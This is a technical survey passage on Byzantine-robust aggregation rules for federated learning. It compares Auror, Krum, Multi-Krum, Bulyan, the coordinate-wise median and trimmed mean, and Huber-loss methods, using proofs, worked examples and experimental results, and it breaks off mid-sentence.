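In 2016, the security researchers Shiqi Shen, Shruti Tople and Prateek Saxena introduced Auror, a defence for neural networks trained jointly by clients who may be hostile. It sorts the clients' values into two clusters and drops the smaller one. Given 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100 and 100, it would drop the two 100s and recover the honest clients' exact mean, 1.2. Auror removes suspect values, as Cretu and colleagues did when they cleaned the training data of anomaly detectors, whereas a median keeps every value but limits its influence.

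The table compares the citations in three early papers on aggregation rules. For the paper by Yin and colleagues, it covers those in the introduction and the review of earlier work.

| Earlier work | Krum preprint, March 2017 | Chen and colleagues, October 2017 version | Yin and colleagues, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine generals (1982) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approximate agreement | Yes | No | No |
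| Su and Vaidya (2016) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robust statistics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues (2014) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Krum | – | Yes | Yes |
| Auror (2016) | No | No | No |
| Poisoned anomaly detectors | No | No | No |

Chen and colleagues clearly borrowed the geometric median from statistics. They cite a 1991 result by Hendrik Lopuhaä and Peter Rousseeuw for its breakdown point of one half, and a 2015 paper by Stanislav Minsker for a more precise guarantee. They learned of Krum only while preparing their paper, so it probably did not give them the idea.

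Krum looks more like independent work. Its 25 references include none on robust statistics, and the reasoning in the preprint starts from distances and majorities. Blanchard and colleagues first consider finding the $n-f$ vectors that lie closest together, but reject this because there are too many subsets to search, about $5 \times 10^{20}$ for 100 clients of which 20 are Byzantine. Statisticians had already studied a similar idea, the minimum covariance determinant, and had developed faster approximations. When Blanchard and colleagues mention a "median technique", they mean that the median of more than $2f$ values always lies between honest ones. This is the reasoning behind approximate agreement, and it does not use probability.

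The different backgrounds also led to different guarantees. Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum reaches a region where the true gradient is small, even for error functions that are not bowl-shaped. They did not prove how fast it gets there or how accurate the model will be with a given amount of data, as Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both point out. The theorems of these two later groups give error rates, as is usual in statistics.

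Still, a missing citation is weak evidence that someone did not know a piece of work. Lili Su co-wrote the 2016 papers on faulty agents, yet her 2017 paper with Chen and Xu doesn't cite them. Blanchard and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite Nancy Lynch's 1996 textbook on distributed algorithms when they assume that Byzantine machines can collude. Lynch co-invented approximate agreement, and her textbook covers it, so either group could have met the trimmed mean there.

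NIPS published three reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, and none of them mentioned robust statistics or poisoned anomaly detectors. One reviewer knew of no earlier paper on learning that took this view of fault tolerance. Another, who worked in machine learning and claimed no expertise in distributed computing, asked for a reference to early work on distributed training. This reviewer also doubted that anyone needed Krum, because it did worse than averaging when no client was Byzantine.

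Krum's developers moved towards the language of security during 2017. In March, their practical examples of Byzantine failures were stalled processes and biases in how the data are distributed. By July, a *Brief Announcement* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues at a distributed-computing conference described malicious adversaries trying to attack the learning system. The abstract of the conference version of the Krum paper then listed attackers among the causes of failure, and its title included "Adversaries". The mathematics needed no change, since a Byzantine client could already do anything.

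By March 2018, Yin and colleagues could review Huber's robust statistics, median-of-means, Su and Vaidya's work on optimisation, and Krum together, but their review still did not include the research on poisoned anomaly detectors. The best explanation for why ANTIDOTE and the method of Chen and colleagues use the same median is therefore that both drew on a common source in statistics.

In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault considered the methods used in security and fraud detection, which rely mostly on PCA, and judged them impractical for models with very many parameters. Computation time alone does not rule out PCA, because for $n$ updates it can work from their $n^2$ inner products, which take about as long to compute as the distances that Krum uses. A more basic obstacle is that a few hundred updates give little information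 about which of several million directions are normal. In 2020, Minghong Fang and colleagues borrowed explicitly from the older poisoning research, adapting to federated learning a spam-filter defence that rejects inputs that reduce accuracy.

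## The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean as aggregation rules

A server can take the median or trimmed mean of vectors one model parameter at a time. For each parameter, it has a list of $n$ numbers, one from each client. If $V_{i,k}$ is client $i$'s value for parameter $k$, the two rules are

$$F^{\text{med}}_k = \operatorname{median}(V_{1,k},\dots,V_{n,k}), \qquad F^{\text{trim}}_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i\in U_k} V_{i,k},$$

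where $U_k$ contains the clients that remain after the server drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in that list. If the server drops a client's value for one parameter, it may still keep that client's value for the next.

Suppose four honest clients send (1, 6), (2, 7), (3, 9) and (6, 10), and a Byzantine client sends (50, −40).

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients | (3, 8) |
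| Average of all five | (12.4, −1.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 7) |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | (3.67, 7.33) |
| Average of the four values nearest the median | (3, 8) |

No client sent (3, 7). The median took its first value from the third client and its second from the second client.

### Two kinds of trimming

The last two rows of the table are both trimmed averages, but they trim differently. Yin and colleagues drop a fixed share of the values from each end of the list, while Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, average the $n-f$ values nearest the median, a rule they call "mean around median". Both groups also proposed the coordinate-wise median, possibly independently, since Yin and colleagues do not cite the other paper.

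Mean around median discards fewer values than the trimmed mean. With 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, it averages 14 values for each parameter, while trimming 6 from each end leaves 8. In the example, it removes only the Byzantine values and recovers the honest average exactly. But it can drop honest values from one side only. If the Byzantine client had sent 5 instead of 50 for the first parameter, the four values nearest the median would be 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the rule would drop the honest 6.

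Xie and colleagues tested their rules on handwritten digits with 20 clients, 6 of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. With mean around median, the model learned as if there were no attack. It learned slightly more slowly with the coordinate-wise median, and more slowly still with Krum. Their proofs, however, give a weaker guarantee for mean around median than for the median. Both rules provably point in roughly the right direction on average if the true gradient is long enough compared with the typical error of one honest update. In this experiment's setting, the proofs require it to be at least 3.7 times as long for the median and 11.8 times for mean around median. These thresholds rise with the number of honest clients, although more honest clients should make the task easier, so the bounds are probably loose.

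Working one parameter at a time can also protect against corruption that affects every client's vector. Suppose ten clients train a model with ten parameters, and someone tampers with the network so that each client's vector arrives with one wrong value, in a different position each time. Each parameter's list still has nine correct values, so the coordinate-wise median stays within their range. A rule that outputs one of the vectors it received, as Krum does, must output a corrupted one. The median also requires less computation than Krum. For $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, it takes on the order of $dn$ steps, like averaging, while Krum takes on the order of $dn^2$.

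### How accurate the two rules are

Yin and colleagues proved how close training gets to the best model when a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients is Byzantine and each client has $N$ data points. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, which enlarges the error further, the results are

$$\text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}, \qquad\qquad \text{median: } \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} + \frac1N.$$

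The term $1/\sqrt{nN}$ is the ordinary error of learning from $nN$ data points, and it remains when every client is honest.

The term $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$ is the damage from Byzantine clients. An honest update averages over $N$ data points, so its standard deviation $\sigma$ in one coordinate is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon\sigma$. Suppose there are very many clients and a tenth of them send enormous values. The median of all the values then exceeds 55.6% of the honest ones instead of 50%. If the honest values are normally distributed, the median shifts by only $0.14\sigma$, however large the hostile values are.

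The extra $1/N$ arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Suppose each data point gives a value drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which most values are small and a few are large. With one data point per client, the median of the clients' values approaches about 0.69 rather than the mean of 1 as the number of clients grows. When each client averages more data points, the distribution of those averages is more symmetrical, so the gap shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.033 with 10 data points per client and 0.0033 with 100.

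The $1/N$ term in the median's guarantee matters when clients outnumber the data points on each client. In a round with $n = 6{,}500$ phones holding $N = 50$ examples each, $1/N$ is about 11 times $1/\sqrt{nN}$. The trimmed mean therefore has a better guarantee for phones, while the median's is nearly as good when a few organisations each hold a lot of data.

No method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate in $\varepsilon$, $n$ and $N$ by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. Yin and colleagues showed this for the simple task of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. To see why some damage is unavoidable, consider two possible worlds in which the honest values have the same spread but centres $0.28\sigma$ apart. The distributions overlap so much that Byzantine clients making up a tenth of the total can fill in the difference, so the server receives the same mix of values in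 both worlds. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least $0.14\sigma$ in one of them, which is as far as the attacker could push the median.

With 10 Byzantine clients among 1,000, and ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's rate gives an error about 1.3 times that of an attack-free average. The rate for the method of Chen, Su and Xu has $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and gives an error about 4.2 times that of the attack-free average.

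### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume that every honest client draws its data independently from the same distribution, which is rarely true of phones or hospitals. The median also requires the gradients of single data points to have limited variance and skewness. The trimmed mean requires the stronger condition that gradients become exponentially rarer the more extreme they are. Malicious values that remain after trimming lie between honest ones, so they can do more harm if some honest values are extreme.

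The strongest result, which bounds the distance to the best model, requires a strongly convex error function. For other convex functions, Yin and colleagues bound how far the model's error is above the lowest possible error. For the non-convex functions of neural networks, they show only that the gradient becomes small in some round, which can also happen when the model is poor. The theorem for the median also requires several times more clients than parameters, which is almost never the case for neural networks.

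Both rules can also work with less communication. In a one-round version, each client trains a model to completion and the server takes the median of the finished models. Yin and colleagues proved the same rate for this version when the error function is quadratic. In *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021) let one trusted machine solve a full optimisation problem on its own data in each round, corrected by the median or trimmed mean of all machines' gradients. The error depends on $\varepsilon$, $n$ and $N$ in the same way, but the method needs a machine known to be honest.

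### The 2018 experiments

Yin and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, evenly among the clients. In the first two experiments, Byzantine clients replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$, so a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients normally. In the one-round experiment, Byzantine clients used random labels. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

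| Model | Clients (Byzantine) | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | – |

Averaging lost 11 points when two of the 40 clients had mislabelled data, although those clients sent no extreme values. The median and the trimmed mean both recovered nearly all of this loss. With the convolutional network, averaging lost 17 points, of which the median recovered 10 and the trimmed mean 13.

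These conditions were easy for the trimmed mean because the researchers set its trimming fraction to the true share of Byzantine clients, and the attackers did not try to exploit the aggregation rule.

### Guessing the number of Byzantine clients

The server can compute the median without estimating $f$, and the median only requires that most clients be honest. The trimmed mean needs $b \ge f$, because otherwise an arbitrarily large value from an attacker can survive the trimming. Mean around median also needs an estimate of $f$ for the same reason.

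Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measured how a wrong estimate of that number affects accuracy. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients and trimmed-mean aggregation. Byzantine clients sent random vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing would achieve 10%.

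| Dropped from each end | No Byzantine clients, similar data | No Byzantine clients, very different data | 4 Byzantine clients, similar data | 4 Byzantine clients, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Underestimating $f$ by one ruined the model. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when the clients had similar data and by 11 points when their data were very different. Dropping seven values from each end of a list of 16 leaves the middle two, whose mean is the median, so the last row also shows how the coordinate-wise median would perform. The median doesn't require knowing $f$, but in this experiment its accuracy was between 2 and 22 points lower than that of a correctly set trimmed mean. The gap was largest when no client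 was Byzantine and the clients' data were very different.

Chen, Zhang and Huang explain this with the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. If $\bar V$ is the average of the honest updates, a rule has coefficient $\kappa$ when it always satisfies

$$\|F - \bar V\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|V_i - \bar V\|^2.$$

They proved that any rule built to withstand $\hat f$ Byzantine clients, when the true number is $f \le \hat f$, has $\kappa \ge \hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. With 16 clients of which 4 are Byzantine, this minimum rises from 0.5 for a correct guess of 4 to 1.4 for a guess of 7. Because $\kappa$ multiplies the spread of the honest updates, overestimating the number of Byzantine clients loosens the error bound more when clients' data differ more.

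The best-known bounds on $\kappa$ also differ between the two rules. With one Byzantine client among 100, the bound is about 0.06 for a correctly set trimmed mean and 4.1 for the median. The median's bound stays high because the median of a list can lie almost one standard deviation from its mean even when no client is Byzantine.

A correct estimate of $f$ for the whole population may still be wrong for a particular round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that both rules depend on the Byzantine share among the clients in each round. Suppose 30% of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks ten clients at random. More than three of them will be Byzantine in about 35% of rounds, which defeats a trimmed mean set to drop three values from each end. At least half will be Byzantine in about 15% of rounds,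 which can defeat the median too, though sampling more clients makes this rarer.

### Huber loss

Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, set out to combine the accuracy of the trimmed mean with the median's independence from $f$. They used a function that Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

$$\phi_T(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & \text{if } u \le T,\\ Tu - \tfrac12 T^2 & \text{if } u > T.\end{cases}$$

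The server outputs the vector $s$ that minimises $\sum_i N_i\,\phi_T(\|s - V_i\|)$, where $N_i$ is the number of data points on client $i$. Updates within a distance $T$ of $s$ count as in an average, while those further away pull on $s$ with a fixed strength, as in a geometric median. The rule therefore gives the average when $T$ is very large and the geometric median when $T$ is very small.

With equal weights and $T = 0.5$, the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100 and 100 give $s = 1.4$. The two hostile values pull $s$ upwards with a combined strength of $2T = 1$, and the five honest values, whose mean is 1.2, balance this when $5(s - 1.2) = 1$.

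Zhao and colleagues proved that the Huber rule's error depends on $\varepsilon$ in nearly the best possible way, using a $T$ that depends on $d$, $N$ and the noise in the data, but not on $\varepsilon$. As the Byzantine share approaches one half, the error bound grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}$, compared with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for the trimmed mean, which by then discards most of the honest values. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, these factors are 2.2 and 5. In tests on MNIST with 500 clients, the median and trimmed mean were only slightly worse than the Huber rule when 20% of clients were Byzantine, but much worse at 40% under an attack designed against the trimmed mean.

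These results mostly concern clients with similar data. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, found that the Huber rule can fail badly when clients' data differ and hostile updates are large. Every distant update still shifts the aggregate, and the resulting bias accumulates over many rounds. In their analysis, the right threshold also depends on $\varepsilon$, so the rule again requires an estimate of $f$.

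Their alternative gives no weight to updates beyond the threshold, and it recovers the honest mean of 1.2 in the seven-value example. They set the threshold using the coordinate-wise median and the MAD, the measure of spread that ANTIDOTE used. They advise assuming the largest tolerable $f$ when the true number of Byzantine clients is unknown. The table shows MNIST accuracy in percent with 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, and half of the data sorted by label before distribution.

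| Rule | Random noise | Bit-flipping attack | Honest average, reversed and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 94.6 | 91.1 | 86.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.5 | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| Huber | 96.6 | 9.8 | 80.2 |
| Zero weight beyond the threshold | 96.6 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

The new rule removes distant updates, so it should do well against the last attack, whose vectors Wang and colleagues made seven times as long as the honest average so that they would stand out. Still, the coordinate-wise median did better than the Huber rule under both of the damaging attacks.

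### Keeping the old rules and adding updates

In 2025, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, proposed improving the inputs instead of the rule. In each round of their method, FoundationFL, the server does the following:

1. It forms one vector from the largest value of each parameter and another from the smallest.
2. It measures each client's distance to the nearer of these two vectors.
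3. It picks the client for which this distance is greatest and makes copies of its update, by default half as many as there are clients.
4. It takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the real updates and the copies together.

*FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a different defence, attributes the method's success to the lower variance of the enlarged set, which makes hostile updates easier to filter out. In one test with the median, the variance fell from 3.39 to 0.41.

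In the reported experiments with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, an attack designed against these two rules raised the error on MNIST to 27% for the trimmed mean and 23% for the median. FoundationFL lowered both errors to 5%, the same as averaging without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, it lowered the error from 47% to 19% for the trimmed mean and from 35% to 18% for the median. The trimmed mean also worked when $f$ was unknown. Its error on MNIST stayed between 5% and 8% when the server dropped 30 values from each end although only 10 or 20 clients were Byzantine. The range was the same when the server estimated $f$ by sorting the updates into two clusters and counting the smaller one, much as Auror did in 2016.

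The theory is less reassuring, because the proof assumes that the server makes the extra updates from clean data, whereas in practice it copies a client's update, which may be Byzantine. In the example with five clients, the vectors of largest and smallest values are (50, 10) and (1, −40). The Byzantine update (50, −40) is 49 away from the nearer of these vectors, and every honest update is within about 47 of its nearer one, so the server copies the Byzantine update. With two copies added and one value dropped from each end, the trimmed mean changes from (3.67, 7.33) to (22.2, −11.6), which is worse than the plain average. The median gives (6, 6), which is still within the honest range.

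The attacker can send values that are very high for some parameters and very low for others, so that the update is far from both extremes. In this example, the attacker could send (1,000,000, −999,990) and the server would still copy it. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the added updates. But their attacker knows the rule and every client's update, and could use these to work out which update the server will copy.

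## Krum and other rules that discard distant updates

Unlike the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which treat each coordinate separately, Krum compares whole updates. It measures how far each client's update lies from the others and outputs the one with the closest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. They derived it by combining two simpler rules, one that colluding clients can defeat and one that takes too long to compute.

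### Combining two flawed rules

One way to find a central update is to pick the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If $A$ is the average of all $n$ updates, then for any vector $U$

$$\sum_i \|U - V_i\|^2 = n\,\|U - A\|^2 + \sum_i \|V_i - A\|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $U$, so the rule picks the update nearest to the average. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. If two Byzantine clients both send 100, the rule outputs 1.4, which does little harm. But if one sends 100 and the other sends 17.67, the average of all seven values is also 17.67, and the rule outputs that. If the first sends a million, the second can make the rule output about 167,000.

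The other rule computes the diameter of every group of $n-f$ updates, which is the largest distance between any two members, and keeps the group with the smallest diameter. In the example, there are 21 groups of five values. When both Byzantine clients send 100, the honest group has a diameter of 0.4, and every other group contains a 100 and has a diameter above 98. This rule is much harder to manipulate, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clients.

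Krum adds up squared distances like the first rule, but only over enough neighbours to make up a majority, like the second. Each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. The server outputs the update with the lowest score. With seven clients, two of them Byzantine, each score covers three neighbours:

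| Value | Three nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.3, and 1.0 or 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 (both) | 100, 1.4, 1.3 | about 19,464 |

The three middle values tie. Krum breaks ties in favour of the client with the lowest number, so it outputs 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 depending on how the server numbered the clients. The value of 17.67 that defeated the first rule would score about 804.

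### The resilience theorem

Blanchard and colleagues also defined what a rule should achieve. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $G$ a random honest update, which equals $g$ on average. A rule $F$ is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90°, if two conditions hold whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send. The first is

$$\langle \mathbb E F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0,$$

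which means that the output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the gradient. The second is that for $r = 2, 3, 4$, the moment $\mathbb E\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products $\mathbb E\|G\|^{r_1}\,\mathbb E\|G\|^{r_2}\cdots$ whose exponents add up to $r$. This prevents the output from occasionally being enormous compared with honest updates.

They proved that Krum has this property if honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and

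$$n > 2f+2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma < \|g\|,$$

$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}.$$

The angle then satisfies $\sin\alpha = \eta(n,f)\sqrt d\,\sigma/\|g\|$.

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum selects a Byzantine update. Its score is no higher than that of any honest client, so it is enough to bound the honest scores. An honest client has $n-f-2$ neighbours, which leaves $f+1$ other updates. At least one of those is honest, because only $f$ clients are Byzantine. All the client's neighbours, including any Byzantine ones, are no further away than that honest update. This is why Krum counts $n-f-2$ neighbours. The selected update also has at least $n-2f-2$ honest neighbours, which is at least one because $n>2f+2$, so a low score means that it lies near honest updates.

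The condition on the gradient is much harder to meet. The error in one honest update typically has length $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, and the true gradient must be more than $\eta$ times as long. With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 9.5. Clients can reduce the error by averaging over more data, but if the error from a single data point is ten times as long as the gradient, each client needs more than 9,100 data points per round. When training has halved the gradient's length, each client needs four times as many.

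In the 2017 conference paper's experiments, honest clients computed their gradients from only three examples, a choice that a NIPS reviewer questioned. The experiments were therefore probably outside the range of the theorem, and Krum's success in them is evidence that the condition is stricter than necessary. With 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, Krum's threshold $\eta$ is 14.4, compared with the 3.7 that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proved for the coordinate-wise median. Some of the difference arises because Blanchard and colleagues' proof adds up error bounds for every client that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one. As a result, when a fifth of clients are Byzantine, $\eta$ rises to about 36 for 100 clients and 330 for 1,000.

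The condition must also fail at some point in ordinary training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the noise usually doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their result as convergence to a region where $\|g\| \le \eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$. Inside that region, the noise can hide Byzantine updates that bias the server's choice.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, studied clients that add random noise to their updates for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what an update reveals about any single data point. They proved that no aggregation rule can then satisfy a condition of this form for all parameter values. The noise stays the same size however small the gradient becomes, so the condition fails wherever the gradient is small enough. They therefore required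 the condition only where the gradient is larger than some threshold, and accepted that training may stop improving once the gradient reaches that threshold. Larger batches lower the threshold, while stronger privacy and more parameters raise it.

### Resemblance to older outlier detectors

Nearest-neighbour anomaly detectors have long scored each point by its distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours and flagged the points with the highest scores. Krum scores updates in a similar way but keeps the one with the lowest score.

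Detectors often use a small $k$, which works when outliers are isolated, but Krum must also handle colluding clients, which can send identical vectors. With $k=1$, each of the two 100s in the example would have the other as its neighbour at distance zero, so both would score better than every honest value. Krum prevents this by using more than $f-1$ neighbours, since each of $f$ colluders has only $f-1$ fellow colluders.

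The rule that selects the tightest group resembles the minimum covariance determinant, which measures a group's tightness by a measure of its volume. It also resembles the minimum volume ellipsoid, the smallest ellipsoid that contains a fixed share of the points, usually about half. Neither can replace the diameter as the measure of tightness in federated learning, because with fewer updates than parameters, every group is flat in some direction and has zero volume, so all groups tie.

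*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, calls the tightest-group rule "reminiscent" of the minimum volume ellipsoid. Two of the three had helped develop Krum, so they knew of this resemblance by 2018. But the Krum preprint cites no work on these estimators or on nearest-neighbour detectors, so the similarities are not evidence that one method came from another.

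### Hiding a large change in one parameter

The same 2018 paper raised a serious objection to Krum and other distance-based rules. The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared differences in all $d$ parameters. If each parameter has variance $\sigma^2$ across honest updates, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, even though they are close in each parameter. An attacker can therefore make a very large change to a single parameter without moving the update unusually far from the others.

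A Byzantine client can send the average of the honest updates with one parameter changed by $\gamma$. This update's squared distance from an honest update is about $d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ is below $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, that is less than $2d\sigma^2$, the approximate squared distance between two honest updates, so Krum will prefer the Byzantine update. For a model with 2.4 million parameters, like the smallest of Google's keyboard models, the attacker can move one parameter by about $1{,}500\sigma$ in every round. The coordinate-wise median would stay within the range of the honest values, typically a few $\sigma$ wide.

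This is consistent with Krum's theorem, which limits the total length of the error but allows the attacker to put all of it into one parameter. The theorem also guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. A neural network's loss function has many such points, and some correspond to useless models. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault used the attack to steer training towards such models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

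A year later, in their paper on fast aggregation, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that weaker guarantees like Krum's may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. They estimated that finding the most harmful vector Krum would still accept takes about $10^{20}$ operations per round for 100 clients and a billion parameters. But the one-parameter attack needs little more than the honest average, which takes about $10^{11}$ operations to compute. The greater obstacle for a real attacker is seeing the honest updates in time.

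### Bulyan

The 2018 paper's remedy, Bulyan, uses distances to select updates and then trims each parameter separately:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winning update aside and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected $n-2f$ of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values nearest to that median.

With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, Bulyan selects 12 updates and, for each parameter, averages the 4 values closest to the median. At most 4 of the 12 selected updates are Byzantine, so the median always lies within the range of the honest values. An update containing a value $1{,}500\sigma$ away may be selected, but that value is then left out of the average. Bulyan reduces the error an attacker can cause in one parameter from the order of $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ to the order of $\sigma$.

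Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of the clients being Byzantine, while Krum tolerates almost half. Two Byzantine clients require at least 11 clients, so Bulyan's guarantee doesn't cover the example with two hostile values among seven. Its condition on the gradient is also no weaker than Krum's, since Guerraoui and colleagues give both rules the same constant $\eta$. Bulyan removes only values that stand out, and *A Little Is Enough* (2019) defeats both of its steps with small changes that stay within the range of honest values.

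### Corruption spread across every update

Krum assumes that at least $n-f$ updates arrive entirely intact. Xie and colleagues considered more general corruption, in which up to $f$ of the $n$ values for each parameter may be wrong, and the wrong values can belong to different clients for different parameters. They call a rule dimensional Byzantine resilient if it meets the two conditions of the 2017 definition under this kind of corruption.

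They proved that no rule that outputs one of the updates it received can have this property. If ten updates each arrive with one wrong value in a different position, as in the earlier example, the server has to output a corrupted one. The attacker can give the wrong value the opposite sign to the gradient's value in that position and make it large enough that $\langle \mathbb E F, g\rangle$ is as negative as the attacker likes. The proof applies to Krum whatever score it uses.

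To test this, Xie and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 20 clients. For each of the first 1,000 parameters, they flipped four bits in one of the 20 clients' values. The network still learned well with the coordinate-wise median and with mean around median. Krum produced a poor model, even when they tried different settings for the number of Byzantine clients. So did Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several updates, because each of those updates could contain corrupted values.

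Such corruption could come from a faulty network, or from an attacker who tampers with messages or with one of several servers. An attacker who controls only some of the clients cannot cause it, and against such an attacker, discarding whole updates sometimes works better than taking medians. In another of their experiments, 6 of the 20 clients sent the sum of the honest gradients, reversed and multiplied by $10^{20}$. Krum learned more slowly than averaging did without an attack but reached the same accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median led to poor models. This is probably because six extreme values on the same side shift a median in every round, whereas Krum removes them.

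### Multi-Krum

Even when no client is Byzantine, Krum uses only one client's update and discards the rest. With 20 honest clients, the error of one update is typically $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times that of the average of all 20. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that Krum may need up to $n$ times as many training steps as averaging. When Xie and colleagues ran experiments without an attack, training with Krum was among the slowest, while Multi-Krum did as well as averaging.

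Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the seven-value example, with $m = n-f = 5$, it averages the five honest values and outputs their mean, 1.2. But setting $m$ this way requires knowing $f$, and the NIPS reviewer who questioned the batches of three examples also asked how a server could know it. If the server in the example assumes one Byzantine client instead of two, Multi-Krum averages six values, including one 100, and outputs 17.7. Krum still outputs 1.2 with the same wrong assumption.

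*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, from the federated learning framework Flower, implements both Krum and Multi-Krum. The operator supplies the number of malicious clients and the number of updates to select, which is one for Krum.

The 2017 preprint sketched a proof that a slower version, which runs Krum $m$ times and removes the winner each time, is resilient. It left open whether computing the scores once and averaging the best $m$ updates is also resilient. *Supplementary proofs*, written for the 2019 training framework AggregaThor, proved that it is for $m$ up to $n-f-2$, using the 2017 definition of resilience and the same kind of condition on the gradient.

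Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe their own result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. That is accurate only for a stronger notion of robustness, based on the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which compares a rule's squared error with the spread of the honest updates. Any number larger than a valid $\kappa$ is also valid, so a published coefficient may say more about the proof than about the rule. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the optimal coefficient, the smallest value that always works:

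$$\kappa^* = \sup_{V_1,\dots,V_n,\;S}\; \frac{\|F(V_1,\dots,V_n) - \bar V_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|V_i-\bar V_S\|^2}.$$

Here $S$ is any set of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar V_S$ is the average of their updates. The definition does not involve probability, and it does not require honest clients to have similar data or the gradient to have a large norm.

Their proof for Krum and Multi-Krum has two main steps. (They count $n-f-1$ neighbours, one more than the original rule, and divide each score by $n-f$.) First, the selected updates have low scores. Their average score is no higher than the average honest score, which is at most twice the spread in the denominator. Second, an update with a low score must be near the honest average, because its closest $n-f$ updates, including itself, have at least $n-2f$ members in common with the honest set. Together these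 steps give

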